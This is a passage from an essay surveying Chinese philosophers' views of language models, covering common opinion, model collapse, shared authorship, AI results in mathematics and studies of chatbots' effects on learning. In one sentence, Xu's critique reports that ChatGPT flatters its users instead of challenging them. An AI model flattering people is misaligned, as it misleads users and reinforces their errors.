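Jiang looks for a third possibility in a double movement of recursion. A process is recursive when it works on its own results, and Sora does this in a simple sense. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, each step beginning where the previous one stopped. Jiang finds the negative potential in a second recursion, which lets him understand Sora's output as a "weak image". The abstract explains neither term. A weak image might be one that isn't treated as a record of the world as it is, and viewers who saw Sora's output that way would be harder to fool.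 But a generated video becomes weak in this sense only when someone knows how the program made it.

### Threat or extension

Jiang's clearest answer on language models is about asking questions. Zhang quotes him as saying in 2023 that as long as people can still ask in different and open ways, their thinking still has power and life. Zhang then asks how thought can stay independent and original once people are used to thinking with ChatGPT's help. Jiang replies that philosophy has always consisted of curiosity and questions, and that people reach agreement by questioning one another, so in this respect ChatGPT is a healthy medium. He sees trouble starting when people credit AI with originality and "lie flat", a Chinese expression for giving up on effort. In that case he blames people, who invented a good tool and failed to use it well.

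This is sensible advice, but it puts nearly all the responsibility on the user. Later in the interview, Jiang says that AI remains tied to capitalism and still alienates and exploits people, and that big data may be an even more powerful means of doing so. If he is right, some people stop asking questions because a company designed its product to make asking unnecessary, and telling them to try harder won't help much. Asking many questions doesn't prove much either, since many chatbots end an answer by suggesting what to ask next, and a user can keep going without thinking of a single question.

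Jiang also admits that AI may develop so fast that people can no longer converse with it as equals. In August 2024 he thought that people and AI were still in healthy competition, and he hoped for a partnership in which people kept control of the future. Models have improved greatly since then and already outdo experts in some fields, so equality is now weak support for his optimism. The comparison with a mother supports it better, because children learn from someone who knows far more than they do. The important question is whether they can later manage without her. Similarly, a student has extended her thinking if she works through a proof with a chatbot and can explain it to a friend the next day without the chatbot's help.

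## How other Chinese philosophers judge language models

Jiang's essays on AI seem to have started little open debate. Nobody appears to have published a reply to *AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine*, though one may exist in a less visible journal. Wu Jing, a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University who also uses Deleuze to think about AI, published an article in 2023, before Jiang's essay, that cites him only as the translator of *A Thousand Plateaus*. Two Fudan philosophers, Wang Jinlin and Sun Xiangchen, wrote after the essay and don't cite him. All three address several of the same questions as Jiang and often reach different conclusions.

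### Common opinion and the missing body

Xu Yingjin thinks ChatGPT encourages what Sartre called "bad faith", usually translated into Chinese as "self-deception", by repeating what Heidegger's anonymous "they" already believe. Sartre's example is a café waiter who plays the part so thoroughly that he treats himself as unable to be anything else. ChatGPT learns from statistics, so unusual views count for little, and its data come from the past. Xu suspects that a ChatGPT built in Ptolemy's time would have marked Copernicus wrong forever. Some of the people who assessed text for OpenAI were workers in Kenya earning less than two dollars an hour, and people in a hurry tend to give conventional judgements. ChatGPT also flatters its users instead of challenging them. Someone who relies on it for long enough may sense that an answer is wrong and still think that ChatGPT can hardly be mistaken.

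Xu's best point is that nobody takes responsibility for a sentence from ChatGPT, whereas when a newspaper prints a politician's cliché, readers know who said it and who reported it. The point about flattery fits less well with the rest of the argument, because a program that agrees with two users who hold opposite opinions drives them apart rather than towards a common view. Xu could reply that both users still hear only what they already think, which is enough for self-deception.

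On 17 February 2023, Xu asked ChatGPT to write the last conversation between Brutus and Caesar. Its Brutus pleaded that irresistible forces had driven him to the murder and hoped that Caesar's soul would rest in heaven, which is odd because Brutus died before Christianity began. Asked separately why the real Brutus did it, the program gave the textbook political reasons, which it had left out of the dialogue. Xu then suggested that both men loved the same woman. ChatGPT made Brutus announce this, and Caesar had to point out that it contradicted Brutus's political motives. In the version that Xu wrote for comparison, Brutus shouts that the killing has nothing to do with the woman and starts talking about Cleopatra, and Caesar asks why he is so upset at hearing the woman's name.

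Xu's scene is plainly better, because his Brutus is hiding something. But Xu was judging his own work, and he tested only one early program on one scene. He predicted that later versions would also fail, partly because developers train them on short passages and they can't connect distant parts of *War and Peace*. Current models can take in a whole novel at once. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers to compare short imitations of well-known authors without knowing who or what had written them. The judges preferred the human imitations to those of ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the model's once the researchers had trained it on an author's books. Imitating an author's style is easier than inventing a character who deceives himself, but the result makes Xu's prediction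 look doubtful.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Have Imagination?* (Xu 2023) gives a more basic reason for the failure, drawing on Miki Kiyoshi (1897–1945), a Japanese philosopher of the Kyoto School who thought that imagination joins reason with feeling. On Xu's reading, imagination in this sense needs a body, a will, practical contact with things and the power to bind people together through shared images such as myths. Xu treats the body as the most important of these and compares ChatGPT to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who learns all about colour in a room where she has never seen any. Connecting cameras to the model wouldn't be enough, because people also have something between sensation and words, such as the rough picture of a thing moving into a container that helps them understand "enter". Even a robot with such pictures couldn't invent a new dish if it couldn't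 taste. It also couldn't fully share people's fear of death, since a copy could always replace it.

This comes close to Jiang's interest in death, but Xu uses death to mark a limit of machines, whereas Jiang hopes it can wake people up. Xu's argument works well for taste and fear, but less well for his example of a novelist imagining life on Venus, where the air pressure is 92 times that on Earth and the clouds are sulphuric acid. The novelist can start from how her own body feels, but she has never been to Venus either, and she learns from physics, as a model can, that she would weigh about a tenth less there. Xu concludes only that AI can't have human imagination in full, so it might still imagine in some other way.

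Xu has since made a narrower criticism. *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* (Xu, 2025) compares the models with Hume's theory of mind, in which ideas and habits build up from repeated impressions. In the models, tokens take the place of impressions, and statistics link them. People can learn from far less, like the uneducated slave boy in Plato's *Meno* who starts doing geometry after a few minutes of Socrates' questions. Xu thinks a different design might still produce general AI, meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks. Wu Chengcheng views the use of big data more favorably and finds support for it in Husserl's idea that people perceive everything within a horizon of further possibilities. Wu Chengcheng sees the difficulty as giving a program a model of the world that can develop over time.

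Xu doesn't want people to stop using chatbots, either. In another article, written some months after ChatGPT's release, he noted that Chinese scientists were already getting help from it. He thought researchers would have to get better at organising knowledge on a large scale, which he considered a weakness of Chinese science education.

### Knowledge that closes in on itself

Wu Jing (2023), in *Will General AI Presuppose an "Axiomatised" Universality?*, focuses less on what the machine lacks than on how it treats knowledge. Deleuze and Guattari thought that older societies ran on codes, which gave each thing a particular meaning, and that capitalism runs on axioms, rules that apply whatever things mean. A lord's claim to part of the harvest depended on who he was and on local custom, but a market price applies to anybody's grain. Wu Jing thinks that general AI treats knowledge in a similar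 way. A village proverb and a laboratory result both become numbers in the same model. Wu Jing also thinks that the more open such a system is in form, the more closed it becomes in content. Any text can go in and anyone can ask a question, but a few companies choose the data and settings, and what doesn't fit drops out.

The best evidence for this closing comes from the computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on text from earlier models gradually lose rare material. They call this "the curse of recursion". Suppose that one sentence in a hundred contains a particular dialect word, and a program writes a hundred new sentences, each with the same 1% chance of containing it. Even with no bias against the dialect, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new sentences will never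 use the word, and neither will its successors.

The word in the example disappears only if developers replace the original sentences with generated ones. If they keep the originals and add the new ones, the word becomes rarer but survives, so developers can prevent much of the damage. The example would work the same way in a country without capitalism. Competition might tempt companies to use cheap generated text, but Wu Jing would have to show that it does, and the resemblance between axioms and models is not evidence of this. The proposed remedies are practical: several models and sources of data, more open-source development, smaller and better-chosen data sets, and corrections from users.

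Wu Jing also explains why users may not notice that anything is missing. In a study Wu cites, people with very different levels of technical knowledge put too much trust in a system's output, and a friendly conversation makes this worse. Sun Xiangchen gave an example of the narrowing itself at a forum on 19 November 2026, which the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (2026) reported in *Walking with the Wise*. Sun had recently asked a language model to review a paper, and the result read like the opinion of an American professor, with Western standards built in.

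### Working with the machine

Wang Jinlin was much more hopeful about language models by 2025 than in the 2023 round table. Wang's "generative rationality" is a kind of reasoning that takes place between people, a model and the sources it searches, and doesn't need a conscious mind of its own. For example, a philosopher might ask a chatbot for objections to an argument. The chatbot searches a library and offers five, and she rejects three and rewrites the other two. In Wang's view, everyone who chose the data, built the model, wrote the request or edited the result shares authorship, so readers should check how a text was produced as well as whether its argument holds.

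This is a sensible way to describe such work without first deciding whether the model understands anything. But in the example, the philosopher still does the rejecting, and Wang agrees that human experts remain indispensable for judging the results. Spreading authorship also worsens Xu's worry about responsibility, because an author who shares a mistake with thousands of strangers may not feel responsible for it. Wang leaves open how to divide the blame.

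Wang relies partly on an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts then had to pick Dennett's real answer to a question from five options. They were right about half the time, when guessing would have given 20%, though Wang reports that they did only slightly better than chance. The result is striking for a model from 2020, but experts could often tell Dennett's answers from the model's.

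Sun Xiangchen went further and used AI to argue on his behalf. In *Philosophical AI*, Sun, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (2026) describe two programs, one based on Sun's writings and the other on those of a famous American feminist philosopher whom they don't name. Sun holds that both the individual and the bond between family members are basic to human life. The American's program generated the reply that families are something people perform under the pressure of power and social norms. Early versions of the debate kept returning to the same points. After several rounds of changes, Sun's program generated the reply that, although family forms are partly constructed, people are also born as somebody's children. It also produced the phrase "a rooted freedom", which Sun had never used but which fitted his theory. He could accept most of its argument, though an unpublished draft of his had approached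 the subject quite differently.

The debate shows that a program can extend a philosopher's position in a direction the philosopher recognises, but not that the extension is good philosophy. Sun judged his own program, there was no blind comparison, and the article doesn't report the American philosopher's opinion of hers. Sun's co-authors work for Microsoft AI Asia, which built the platform. Sun and his co-authors nevertheless call the program a "subject" and compare it to a friend. They think philosophers have wasted their time drawing lines between people and machines, since AI keeps crossing them, and that symbiosis may be the only way forward. Sun sounded less comfortable at the forum in November, where, according to The Paper, he said that anyone could now build such a program and that he found AI oppressive.

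### Whether better models would remove the danger

If the danger comes from what models lack, progress should reduce it. A model that wrote Brutus well would answer one of Xu's complaints, although it would still have no body and no responsibility for its words. For Jiang and Wu Jing, progress could increase the danger, because a more useful model brings more of life into the system that produced it. Recent improvements therefore weaken much of Xu's 2023 criticism but barely affect theirs. Xu partly agrees with them, since he thinks companies that need large audiences will always favour common opinion.

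Wu Jing names things that somebody could change, such as who chooses the data, whereas Jiang looks for a change in people, through negativity or a second birth. Wu Jing's approach is easier to test, and governments and companies can act on it, but it offers little guidance on how someone should live with these systems in the meantime. Sun and Wang expect people to adapt by working with AI. They treat the old idea of an independent subject as part of the problem, and this is their sharpest disagreement with Jiang, who wants to restore that subject.

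### What mathematics shows about creation

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence on whether machines can create. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI does more than find counterexamples to conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

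Nobody had written down the answers, so the programs can't have copied them. This refutes Xu's claim that ChatGPT stops where its training texts end, at least if the claim is about language models in general. It also weakens the story about Copernicus, because developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a correct answer earns a reward even if most of the training text supports a different one.

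Philosophers can still disagree about what kind of creation this is. Wang cites a distinction between combining known ideas, exploring what existing rules allow, and transforming the rules themselves. Solving an old problem is at least exploration, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a proof also changes how they think. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. They think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

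This affects Jiang's advice. In 2024 he thought trouble would start when people credited AI with originality and stopped making an effort. AI now deserves that credit in mathematics, so the claim that machines only repeat what people have said is no longer a reason to make an effort there. The medallists give a better reason, which is that a person who wants to understand a proof has to work through it, whoever found it. Zhu Cheng, a philosopher at Jiang's university, made a similar point at the November forum, saying that people can still enjoy exploring and thinking for themselves even if AI is far cleverer than they are.

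The evidence is weaker in fields without a quick way to check results. Wang cites an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which researchers, rating blind, judged a model's ideas for studies more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same group had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas, and the ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ones. Philosophy is harder still to check, since no experiment shows that an argument about the family is good. Sun expects philosophy to be among the last subjects in which anyone can properly test AI.

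### What chatbots do to people's own thinking

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports the more informative of two recent experiments. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes had only their books and notes, others used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. On a later exam taken without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

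Many pupils had simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. But that chatbot was wrong about half the time, whereas the researchers had given the tutoring version the correct solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of hints and accuracy. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes with school mathematics, which might make copying even more tempting. The study covered only a few sessions at one school.

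The other experiment, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is better known. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people, most of them students in the Boston area, to write short essays while wearing caps that measured the brain's electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

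The experiment can't show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although newspapers took the result as a sign that it does. People naturally show less brain activity when a program does some of their work, as they would when using a calculator. Only 18 people came back for the fourth session, in which the groups swapped methods, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weak. The result about quotations is simpler and more worrying, because people seem to have handed in sentences they had barely read. Even so, most people in every group could quote their essays in the second session, when they had reason to expect the question.

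Wang gives a more encouraging example. Robert Smithson and Adam Zweber had students argue with a chatbot in philosophy classes over several terms. With careful guidance, the students had deeper discussions and became better at critical thinking. Wang describes no comparison with students who argued only with one another, so the guidance may explain much of the improvement. The example fits the Turkish result, in that the design of the exercise mattered more than whether a chatbot was present.

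These findings support part of what Jiang told Zhang in 2024, that people who keep asking questions can use ChatGPT without giving up their own thinking. They also suggest that Jiang blamed users too much, because pupils of the same age at the same school did better or worse depending on which program they got. Experiments like these can't test his larger claim, that human subjectivity is disappearing in front of data. Exam marks and quotations measure what people learned or remembered, and a pupil who copies an answer because she would rather spend the evening writing songs may still be judging for herself. Jiang also thinks the loss began long before chatbots, so the pupils who had only books and notes grew up with it too.
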